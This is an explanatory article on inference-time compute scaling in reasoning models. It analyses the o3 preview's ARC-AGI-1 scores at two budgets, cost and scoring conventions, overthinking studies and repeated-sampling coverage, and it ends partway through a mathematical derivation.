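# Inference-time compute scaling on ARC-AGI and competition mathematics

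## Reasoning models, inference budgets and the tests

Inference-time compute scaling means getting better answers from a trained AI model by letting it use more computation on each problem. Training sets the model's internal parameters, and inference is the use of the trained model to answer questions. The computation used to answer a question is called inference compute or, in much of the literature, test-time compute. The subject drew wide attention in December 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1 with a low compute budget and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, did the testing and reported the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

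Such a score depends on both the model and its inference budget. This matters most when the evaluator testing the model's capabilities can spend only a few dollars per problem, while the deployer who later runs it on real work can afford thousands.

### Tokens, effort and cost

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Companies charge for access by the token. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens (the text the model reads) and $50 per million output tokens (the text it writes) for GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest models.

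A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long line of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI hides this reasoning from users but charges for it at the output rate. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a response can involve anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Users influence the amount through a reasoning-effort setting, which ranges from none through low, medium and high up to max, though not every model accepts every value. At the same setting, a model writes less on an easy question than on a hard one. The amount can also differ greatly between models. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle for which Google's Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons at much greater length, used 138,000, most of them evidently unnecessary for this puzzle.

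A budget is the most inference compute a test or user allows per problem, in tokens, money or time. If the model reaches a token limit before it finishes reasoning, the user still pays for that reasoning and may see no answer, so OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens to begin with. An evaluator who sets the limit too low will record failures on problems the model could have solved.

The other way to spend more is to run the model repeatedly. Each complete, independent attempt is a sample, and a selection rule turns the samples into one submitted answer. The cost then follows from simple arithmetic:

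cost per task = samples × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

At GPT-6 Astra's prices, a 5,000-token puzzle description costs 5 cents per sample to process. The rest of the cost is for output tokens.

| Output tokens per sample | Samples | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | $1.05 |
| 20,000 | 8 | $8.40 |
| 100,000 | 1 | $5.05 |
| 100,000 | 8 | $40.40 |

The costs of longer reasoning and more samples multiply, so using five times the tokens per sample and eight times the samples costs nearly forty times as much. Longer reasoning also reaches a limit sooner than adding samples does. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, a single response from this model can contain at most 128,000 output tokens, which cost $6.40. Spending more than that on output for one problem requires more samples, several calls in sequence, or OpenAI's "pro" mode, which does extra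 work that the user doesn't see but is billed for.

Sequences of calls need a harness, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and repeated attempts. A harness can raise both the score and the cost. One from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to ARC-AGI-1, from 31% to 54%, and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues verified the result. A harness can also save money. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on the third version of the test. The best score was 62.7% with the harness that lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations, reached a best score of 99.9% for about $7,000 less. Choosing a harness, a prompt and a budget that bring out a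 model's best performance is part of what evaluators call elicitation.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One unstated rule turns every input grid into its output grid, and the test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* has a toy example, in which numbers stand for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

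```
example 1      example 2      example 3      test
1 0    1 1     0 0    4 4     0 0    6 6     0 0    ? ?
0 0 -> 1 1     4 0 -> 4 4     6 0 -> 6 6     0 8 -> ? ?
```

The rule is to fill the grid with the one colour present, so the answer is four 8s. Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The submitted grid must match the solution in shape and in every cell, and the test-taker gets two attempts at each test input. A system may draw many more samples before it submits those two attempts. The o3 preview drew 6 per puzzle in one run and 1,024 in the other.

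In ARC-AGI-1's first public competition, in 2020, the best entry solved only 20% of the private puzzles, but all the entries pooled together solved 49%, mostly through brute-force search over small programs. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, took this as a sign that nearly half the test might reward raw computing power, and they designed a second version to resist such search. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but uses larger grids with more objects, and its rules interact or depend on context. In one puzzle, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. People in the designers' tests took 2.7 minutes per puzzle on average, compared with about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. Each puzzle in the final evaluation sets was solved by at least two people, but individual testers got only 66% of the test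 grids they attempted right.

ARC-AGI-3 is interactive. As the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it, each item is a turn-based game on a 64-by-64 grid with sixteen colours and several levels. The player gets no instructions and has to discover by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning. For each level the model completes, the score compares its number of actions with a human's:

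level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the number of actions a model takes to complete a level with a human figure, the median among first-time players who completed it. If the human figure is 10 actions, a model that also takes 10 gets full credit, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. ARC Prize caps a level's score at 1.15 and gives later levels more weight. A model that finishes four of a game's five levels can earn at most 66.7% for that game. ARC Prize originally took the human figure from the second-best player, so reports from the test's launch in March 2026 describe a stricter rule than the present one.

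Only moves in the game count as actions, not reasoning steps, tool calls or retries inside the model. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a later paper on the benchmark, points out that the scoring penalizes exploratory moves quadratically but does not penalize internal computation. A model with a large budget can therefore reason at length about every move without lowering its score. The expense appears separately, as the cost of the run. The foundation limits that expense by stopping a model once it has taken five times the human number of actions on a level, when finishing the level would earn at most 4%.

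ARC Prize divides the items of each version by who may see them.

| | Public | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 training, 400 evaluation | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 training, 120 evaluation | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 games | 55 games | 55 games |

Anyone can download the public items. The semi-private set is for testing commercial models, which run on their makers' servers, so ARC Prize has to send the puzzles out and requires the companies not to keep them. The private set is used for the prize competition, and very few people have access to it. Scores on different sets are not interchangeable. ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles are easier than its semi-private ones, while ARC-AGI-2's evaluation sets are closely matched. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's 2026 paper describes the public games as the easier ones, but its current testing policy describes them as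 harder than the semi-private set.

The same policy sets the test conditions for most of the published curves. On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tests commercial models without a harness or added tools, calculates cost from retail token prices, and uses a single run of at most $10,000. For the 120 semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, that allows about $83 each. Entrants in the prize competition had $50 for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, so the budgets for the two kinds of result can differ by a factor of 200. The $10,000 cap has not held for ARC-AGI-3, where the GPT-6 Astra runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000. Small differences between single runs should also be read with caution, since a gap of 2.5 points on ARC-AGI-2 amounts to three puzzles.

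### The mathematics tests

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, is a three-hour contest for strong secondary-school students. It has fifteen questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so marking is automatic. Organisers set two papers a year, and AI developers usually report results on one year's thirty questions, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points.

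The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems over two days and gives contestants four and a half hours each day. They write proofs, and graders mark each one out of seven, for a maximum of 42. A correct final answer without a proof earns little. An AI system can sample a hundred proofs of the same statement, but because the proof itself is graded, a person or a model has to read them and choose which to submit.

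FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, goes beyond contest mathematics. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch keeps most of them unpublished. They range from hard undergraduate work to research level, with the research-level problems in the top tier, Tier 4. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large integer or an exact formula, that a program can check and a solver is unlikely to guess. Only the answer is checked, so a model can earn credit even if its reasoning is flawed or incomplete.

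### What a score counts

A tester who collects several samples per problem can report quite different figures from the same run. Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of four AIME questions.

| Question | Correct samples out of 5 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | correct |
| B | 3 | correct |
| C | 1 | wrong |
| D | 0 | wrong |

Single-attempt accuracy is the share of samples that are correct, here 9 out of 20, or 45%. Majority-vote accuracy scores the most common answer to each question, which gives 50%. Coverage, which papers usually write as pass@k for k samples, is the share of questions with at least one correct sample, here 75%.

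Question C accounts for the gap between 50% and 75%, because its right answer is among the samples but is outvoted. Selecting that answer requires a verifier, which is anything that judges whether a candidate answer is correct, such as a program, a proof checker or another model. Coverage is thus an upper limit on what any selection rule could get from those samples, and it overstates what a user would receive without a good verifier. Majority voting also requires answers that can be counted, which is possible for AIME integers and ARC grids but not for Olympiad proofs, because two correct proofs of the same statement rarely look alike.

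### Reading a cost-performance curve

A cost-performance curve plots the score of one model under one protocol against the budget per problem. The cost axis is nearly always logarithmic, so equal distances along it stand for equal multiplications: the step from $1 to $10 is as wide as the step from $10 to $100. Imagine a model that scores 40% at $1 per problem, 50% at $10 and 60% at $100. The three points lie on a straight line,

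score = 40 + 10 × log₁₀(cost in dollars),

and progress looks steady. In money, the first ten points cost an extra $9 and the next ten an extra $90. Every further ten points on this line multiply the bill by ten, and even five points multiply it by about 3.2.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic cost axis means exponential growth in cost. Readers can easily get this backwards because other technology charts usually put the logarithm on the vertical axis, where a straight line means exponential growth in performance. The philosopher Toby Ord plotted the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, against its output tokens, and found a clear linear trend on a logarithmic axis. A straight line is weak evidence of clever reasoning, because results also looked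 roughly straight between about 20% and 80% when researchers simply ran models repeatedly and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

Scores cannot exceed 100%, and over a wide enough range of budgets, the curve of score against compute usually becomes S-shaped. It flattens into a plateau, where more compute no longer raises the score noticeably, and this plateau may be well below 100%. ARC Prize's leaderboard draws a line through each model's scores at different effort levels, and these lines typically flatten as reasoning grows longer.

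Two models can be compared only at budgets where both have scores. A better model might reach the same scores for less money, gain more each time the budget is multiplied, or level off at a higher score. If the new model was tested only at higher budgets than the old one, a chart of their scores cannot distinguish these improvements from the effect of spending more. Price changes also affect the comparison. If a company cuts its token price to a fifth, the model's whole curve moves left by 0.7 units on a base-10 logarithmic cost axis, although the model has not changed. Plotting tokens instead of cost avoids this problem, but a token from a large model takes more computation than a token from a small one.

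## OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1 at two budgets

At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the o3 preview at both the low and high budgets on the 100 semi-private puzzles and the 400 public evaluation puzzles.

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per sample | Listed cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 55,800 | $26 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 55,700 | $4,560 |
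| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | 46,300 | $167 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | 23,200 | $1,900 |

Everything here except the tokens per sample is ARC Prize's own figure. Dividing each token total by the number of puzzles and the number of samples gives the rest:

33.5 million ÷ (100 × 6) ≈ 55,800

5.7 billion ÷ (100 × 1,024) ≈ 55,700

On the semi-private puzzles, the model reasoned at the same length per attempt in both runs, and the extra compute went into making about 170 times as many attempts. The rise from 75.7% to 87.5% is therefore evidence about repeated sampling with some rule for choosing among the results, rather than about longer thinking before each answer.

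On the public set, the average sample in the high-budget run was half as long as in the low-budget run, although the puzzles were the same. ARC Prize does not explain the difference. OpenAI may have used different settings or drawn fewer than 1,024 samples on some puzzles, or one of the token totals may be incomplete. The high-budget run used about 86 times as many tokens on the public set, so the published factor of 172 fits only the semi-private set.

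In the high-budget run, the model wrote 57 million tokens per semi-private puzzle. Ord (2025) put this at about 43 million words, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The time per puzzle rose from 1.3 minutes in the low-budget run to 13.8 minutes, a much smaller increase than in compute, so many of the attempts must have run in parallel. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle for solving the same kind of task.

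### How much the extra compute bought

A 170-fold increase is 2.23 tenfold steps, since log₁₀(170) ≈ 2.23. The semi-private score rose by 11.8 points over those steps:

11.8 ÷ 2.23 ≈ 5.3 points per tenfold increase in compute

This is about 1.6 points per doubling. On the public set the same calculation gives 4.5 points per tenfold increase, using the 86-fold ratio. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of work on the benchmark, treats the semi-private result as a case of severe diminishing returns: *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) counts 12 points for 175 times the cost. (The 175 comes from dividing $4,560 by $26, which ARC Prize had rounded down from $26.80.)

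The result looks better when measured by failures, which roughly halved on both sets. The share of puzzles the model got wrong fell from 24.3% to 12.5% on the semi-private set and from 17.2% to 8.5% on the public set. On the semi-private set, this is equivalent to removing about a quarter of the remaining failures with each tenfold increase in compute. A straight line and this constant-fraction rule both fit the two measured budgets exactly, as any two-parameter curve would, but they diverge at higher budgets. The straight line would reach 100% after roughly another 230-fold increase in compute, at which point the constant-fraction rule would still leave about 6% of the puzzles unsolved. Two points are not enough to tell which is more accurate, or whether the score had already begun to level off.

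A hundred puzzles is also a small sample. If they are treated as random draws from a large pool of similar puzzles, the standard error of a score p on n puzzles is √(p(1−p)/n), or 4.3 points for the low-budget score and 3.3 for the high-budget score. If the two runs had used different puzzles, the 95% interval for the gain would be about 1 to 22 points. But they used the same puzzles, and if the high-budget run solved everything the low-budget run had solved and twelve more, the interval narrows to about 5 to 18 points, or 2 to 8 points per tenfold increase. The public set has four times as many puzzles and gives firmer support for a real gain. Its gain of 8.7 points is more than three standard errors, even if the two runs are treated as using different puzzles. More samples therefore did raise the score, but the figure of 5 points per tenfold increase could be off by half in either direction.

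ARC Prize pointed out that o3 failed to solve about 9% of the public puzzles even at the high budget, and described those puzzles as straightforward for people.

### The undisclosed selection rule

The benchmark accepts two answers per test input, so the 1,024 candidate grids had to be reduced to two. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize has published the rule for choosing them. In ARC Prize's report, Chollet suggested that the model searched through possible lines of reasoning at test time, probably with a second model to evaluate them, but he labelled this as speculation.

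Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), argued for a simpler method in which o3 drew independent samples and took a majority vote. OpenAI's charts for o1, the model before o3, had shown scores for the most common answer among 64 samples. Lambert also used the price of about $5,000 per puzzle, at o1's rate of $60 per million tokens, to estimate that each answer took some 80 million tokens. That is far too many for a single line of reasoning, but it divides into 1,024 samples of about 78,000 tokens. ARC Prize's token totals later lowered the estimate to 55,000 tokens per sample. The almost equal sample lengths in the two semi-private runs fit independent sampling well, since a guided search would probably not have produced them. They do not confirm the majority vote, because a second model could have scored the finished answers instead.

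The difference between voting and verification affects how o3 would have scored with 10,000 samples. Suppose 5% of the samples for a puzzle are right, while two wrong answers each make up 15%. A majority vote with two submissions will fail, and more samples make the failure more certain. A reliable verifier would find the right grid among the first hundred samples or so. With voting, o3's score would stop rising once the votes had settled on every puzzle, but it could keep rising with a verifier.

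Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disclosed the rule for choosing answers in an earlier system, which had GPT-4o write small programs that turn a puzzle's input grids into its output grids. According to Redwood Research's *Getting 50% SoTA on ARC-AGI with GPT*, the method drew about 5,000 programs per puzzle, used about 3,000 more samples to repair the twelve most promising, and kept the programs that reproduced the example grids. A majority vote among those programs chose three answers to submit. Running a program on the examples takes little computation and is a fairly strict check. Chollet pointed out that o3's reasoning was in ordinary language, which a computer cannot execute, so OpenAI could not have tested it this way.

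### One run at three prices

OpenAI had not set a price for o3 when ARC Prize tested it, so every cost figure for the preview is a token count multiplied by an assumed price. ARC Prize has changed that assumed price twice. The table applies each price to the token totals for the semi-private set.

| Date of estimate | Price borrowed from | Price per million tokens | Low-budget run, per puzzle | High-budget run, per puzzle |
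|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

According to Ord, ARC Prize noticed in March 2025 that the price it had assumed for o3 was only a tenth of what OpenAI was charging for o1-pro, a weaker model, and used the o1-pro price until o3 had its own. News reports such as Gülen's *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (2025) then put the high-budget run at about $30,000 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues give $200 and $20,000 for the two runs, although the high-budget run used 172 times as much compute, which at the same rate would come to $34,400.

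The o1-pro price may also have been a poor stand-in because it may already include the cost of repeated sampling. Lambert cited a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that o1-pro picks the most common answer from several parallel responses. If its higher price covers responses left out of the customer's token count, applying that price to a total that already includes all 1,024 samples counts the cost of repeated sampling twice.

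ARC Prize's table still lists one cost from this period, $66,772 for the low-budget run on the public set, or $167 per puzzle. The run used 111 million tokens, so that is about $600 per million, the o1-pro price. ARC Prize first listed the same run at $6,677, almost exactly a tenth as much. At the $80 per million used for the other three rows, it would cost $8,880, or about $22 per puzzle. Because of this error, plotting the public scores against the listed costs shows a gain of 8.7 points for an 11-fold increase in spending, when the tokens grew 86-fold, and makes the slope nearly twice as steep as it should be.

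The price also determined whether the low-budget run stayed within ARC Prize's spending limit, which was $10,000 for the 500 semi-private and public puzzles together, according to Lambert's Interconnects post. At the original price, the run cost about $8,700 and qualified for first place on the public leaderboard. It would have exceeded the limit at o3-pro's price, costing about $11,600, and at o1-pro's, costing about $87,000. The high-budget run never qualified. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reported that it had disappeared from the leaderboard chart after the March restatement.

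The position of o3 relative to other models changed, but the scores, the token counts and the gain per tenfold increase stayed the same.

### Comparison with earlier models

The o3 preview scored far higher than any earlier OpenAI model. Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's co-founder, listed GPT-4o at 5%, o1-preview at 21% and o1 at high effort at 32%, all from 2024. Many readers concluded that a few months of progress had raised scores from 32% to 88%.

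Toby Ord disputed this in the Forethought essay on logarithmic cost charts. ARC Prize had never tested o1 and o3 at the same cost per puzzle, so its chart could not compare them like for like. The low-budget o3 run used more than 10 times as much compute as o1 at its low setting, and the high-budget run more than 1,000 times as much. Ord thought o3 was probably better value for money, because the o1 and o3 points seemed to lie on different trends, but he called this evidence weak. OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing results for both models at overlapping costs.

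After the March 2025 restatement put the low-budget run at $200 per puzzle, Ord went further and argued that o3 was barely above the trend of the o1 models, and that its training on ARC puzzles could easily explain the remaining difference. That conclusion relied on the o1-pro price. At the later figure of $27 per puzzle, the o3 point moves most of the way back to its December 2024 position, and the case for a real improvement is stronger again.

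Results for o1-pro come closest to filling the gap. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 23.3% at low effort on the semi-private set, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* puts its cost at roughly $11 per puzzle. The low-budget o3 run scored 52 points more for about two and a half times the money at current estimates. It also used about 18 times as many tokens, 335,000 per puzzle compared with the roughly 18,000 that $11 buys at $600 per million. For that difference in compute to account for 52 points, o1-pro would have to gain some 40 points with each tenfold increase, about eight times as much as o3 gains. Scores rise faster with compute in the middle of the scale than near the top, but probably not by that much. However, Knoop put o1-pro at around 50% in December 2024, which would halve the difference in scores. On balance, the budgets explain part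 of the jump from o1 to o3, but probably not most of it.

Training on the benchmark's own puzzles is harder to account for. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested model on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the results "tuned" on its chart. This training was legitimate, since *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes these easy puzzles as a way to demonstrate the format and let systems learn the basic concepts. But the o1 models had no comparable preparation, and OpenAI has not released results for an o3 without this training, so nobody outside the company can say how many of the 75.7 points depend on it.

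Accounts also vary on which puzzles OpenAI used for training. Ord named the public test set, and a later ARC Prize post named 75% of the whole ARC-AGI-1 dataset. If either were true, the model would have trained on puzzles that appear in the public evaluation, and its scores of 82.8% and 91.5% there would mean little. The December report is the most specific account and names only the training set. Among eight systems with results on both sets, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found semi-private scores 5 to 38 points below public ones. For o3 the difference was only 7 points at the low budget and 4 at the high budget, which suggests that it had not memorised the public answers.

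### Whether GPT-4 could have done the same

ARC Prize argued that more compute could not have brought GPT-4 to o3's scores. OpenAI's models had gone from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, despite an enormous increase in size. In ARC Prize's view, o3 could combine what it knew into a new procedure for an unfamiliar puzzle, which the earlier models could not do.

This is right about running GPT-4o once per puzzle, but Greenblatt's method complicates it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the method scored 43% with 2,048 GPT-4o programs per puzzle, and that the score rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of programs. Extra compute, a suitable harness and an automatic check had raised a GPT-4 model's score from 5% to 43%.

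The same post estimates that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle. If beating it means scoring 85%, the threshold for ARC Prize's main award, the estimate implies a gain of about 9 points per tenfold increase in programs, continuing for nearly five tenfold increases beyond the data. GPT-4o would then need roughly 100,000 times as many samples as o3 drew in its high-budget run to reach a slightly lower score. This ratio is crude because the samples differ in length and kind, but it is so large that ARC Prize's claim holds in practice even if the ratio is far off. The claim does not show that repeated sampling did little for o3, which used a great deal of it. The comparison with GPT-4o also makes 85% look harder to reach with low-compute methods than it was. By December 2024, a large ensemble of low-compute entries to the prize competition was scoring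 81% on the private puzzles.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 to the public, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported much lower scores on the semi-private puzzles, 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the preview. It accepted images as well as text and had been adjusted for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI data, though some indirect exposure is likely because the puzzles are public. Users of the released version could not access the compute available to the preview. According to The Decoder, the released model was also smaller and had a different architecture.

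The model, the compute and the training data all changed at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the drop from 75.7%. The 41% and 53% scores don't belong on the preview's cost-performance curve, because they aren't from cheaper settings of the same system. But the released o3, with no direct training on the puzzles and no thousand-sample budget, still scored about 20 points more at medium effort than o1 did at high effort, so some of the improvement between the two generations was evidently real.

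ARC Prize also tested the model at high effort, but it often timed out or returned nothing, and it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got about 30 of those right, or 82%. Comparing this with the 53% at medium effort gives a misleading measure of the gain from extra reasoning, because the 82% excludes the 63 unanswered puzzles. The score on all 100 could be anywhere from 30%, if the unanswered puzzles count as wrong, to 93%, if the model would have solved every one of them.

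The true figure is probably well below 82%. ARC Prize found that answers returned early were more often right than those that took more time and tokens. Models with less compute also tended to fail the puzzles that went unanswered. The 37 answers were therefore mostly to easier puzzles. For example, a model that solves 90% of a test's 40 easy puzzles and 25% of its 60 hard ones has a true score of 51%. If time runs out after it has answered 33 easy puzzles and 4 hard ones, it will have about 31 of the 37 right, or 83%.

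Results for o4-mini, a smaller model released on the same day, show the bias clearly. At high effort it answered 29 puzzles and got 89% of them right, which beat o3 on this measure, but at medium effort it had scored 42% to o3's 53%. ARC Prize kept both high-effort results off its leaderboard. Missing answers also make o3's 53% slightly uncertain, because it returned only 93 answers at medium effort and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. If all seven had been right, o3 would have scored 60%.

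Comparing both settings on the same puzzles gives a fair measure of what high effort adds. ARC Prize did this and found that o3 consistently used more tokens at the high setting to reach the same answers.

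## How extra inference compute raises a score

The o3 preview used its larger compute budget to generate more samples, while the high-effort setting of the released o3 used it to reason for longer. A third method is to send an attempt back to the model for revision. These methods fail for different reasons, so two systems with the same budget can have quite different cost-performance curves. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy figures are hard to compare across studies unless each study reports how it used its compute.

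### Longer reasoning in one attempt

A model produces each token from the problem and everything it has written so far, so later steps can use the intermediate results it has written down. With a larger token budget, it can split a calculation into parts, test a guessed rule against the example grids of an ARC puzzle, or notice a contradiction and start again. This method produces a single answer, so it needs no rule for choosing among several. Hariri and colleagues point out a weakness of the method, which is that the model pursues only one line of reasoning and has to correct any early misconception within it.

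In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured the gain from longer reasoning on the 60 AIME questions of 2024 and 2025. They tested two open-weight models with 32 billion parameters each, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B. They controlled the reasoning length by inserting the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop early and forcing it to answer when it reached the limit.

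| Reasoning tokens | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Doubling the budget from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens raised R1-32B's score by 8.7 points, doubling it again to 8,000 added 7.3, and going to 16,000 added only 1.1. The most useful number of tokens also depended on difficulty. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems graded by level, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest. The curve for a whole test therefore combines problems that no longer benefit from more tokens with problems that still do.

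### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

R1-32B and s1-32B both scored slightly lower on AIME at 16,000 tokens than at 12,000, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to overthinking. This is weak evidence of a decline, because R1-32B lost only 0.9 points, or about half a question out of 60, and s1-32B lost 1.8 points, or about one question. The paper gives R1-32B's loss a 95% interval of 0.4 to 1.4 points, which is far too narrow for 60 questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, R1-32B fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, or about five questions.

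Zhou and colleagues also counted how often a longer budget changed an answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and reported that harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones from about 7,000 tokens onward. These counts do not fit the accuracy figures, because the 79 harmful and 24 helpful changes listed from 12,000 tokens onward imply a net loss of 55 correct answers on a 60-question test, yet the score barely changed.

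The reasoning itself is better evidence that overthinking happens. The researchers read 80 cases in which a right answer became wrong. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In one counting problem, R1-32B correctly answered 220 at 4,000 tokens, but at 8,000 it questioned whether it had overcounted and changed the answer to 198. In another 16 cases, the model tried a different method and made an error, and in the remaining 10 its writing became repetitive and unfocused. On AIME, though, the net effect of overthinking looks more like a plateau than a fall.

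Declines are clearer on tasks designed to provoke them. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on trivial counting questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, surrounded by irrelevant mathematics or program code. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning. With a large reasoning budget, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with mathematical distractions and to about 80% with code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 held steady with mathematical distractions and improved with code.

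In another task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Including the same facts about other students, along with their grades, in the prompt largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues also compared the shortest and longest of five answers to the same question, without setting a reasoning budget. When questions contained five mathematical distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was about 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest. This is weaker evidence about the effect of budgets, because a model may write more when it is already failing to solve a question. On logic-grid puzzles, longer answers were less accurate for nearly all the models, but requesting more reasoning had mixed effects. On standard arithmetic tests, the models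 stayed accurate however long they reasoned. Longer reasoning can therefore lower accuracy, especially when a problem contains irrelevant but distracting material, but these results don't suggest that it does so on every test.

### Many samples and coverage

Samples of the same problem differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. Let p be the probability that one sample is right. A sample fails with probability 1 − p, and since the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

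coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table applies this formula to three problems, using the o3 preview's two sample counts.

| Success rate p | 1 sample | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 98.4% | ~100% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 5.9% | 99.997% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 17.0% | 34.8% | 66.7% |

With six samples, the model is almost certain to solve the first problem but unlikely to solve the second. A thousand samples make it almost certain to solve the second as well, but no number of samples helps with the third. A success rate of zero can mean that the model lacks a necessary idea, or that the solution takes more tokens than one sample allows. A tester cannot easily distinguish a rate of zero from a very low one, because a problem with p = 0.001 will go unsolved in 100 samples about nine times out of ten.

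For any single problem with a low success rate, coverage rises steeply, from 10% to 90% as the number of samples increases about 22-fold, whether from 10 to 230 or from 10,000 to 230,000.

### Why a whole test improves slowly

Suppose a test has five equal groups of problems, with success rates of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. Averaging the coverage formula over the groups gives:

| Samples per problem | Coverage of the whole test |
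|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 15.2% |
| 100 | 34.8% |
| 1,000 | 54.7% |
| 10,000 | 74.5% |

Each tenfold increase beyond 10 samples adds almost exactly 20 points, because the model can then solve one more group of problems. Every problem follows a steep curve, but the curves rise at different budgets, so their average is close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in experiments with up to 10,000 samples per problem. For the Llama 3 and Gemma models, coverage rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples. Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on a set of competitive programming problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one sample and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. But the Pythia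 models, which had seen less code in training, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 samples.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the slow rise mathematically. *More Bang for the Buck* has a short derivation that leads to the same law. Let D(p) describe how the success rates are spread over the problems of a test. The share of problems still unsolved after k samples is

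1 − coverage = ∫ (1 − p)^k D(p) dp.

When k is large, nearly all the unsolved problems have very small p, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk). If D(p) behaves like c·p^(α−1) near zero, substituting z = pk gives

1 − coverage ≈ c Γ(α) k^(−α),

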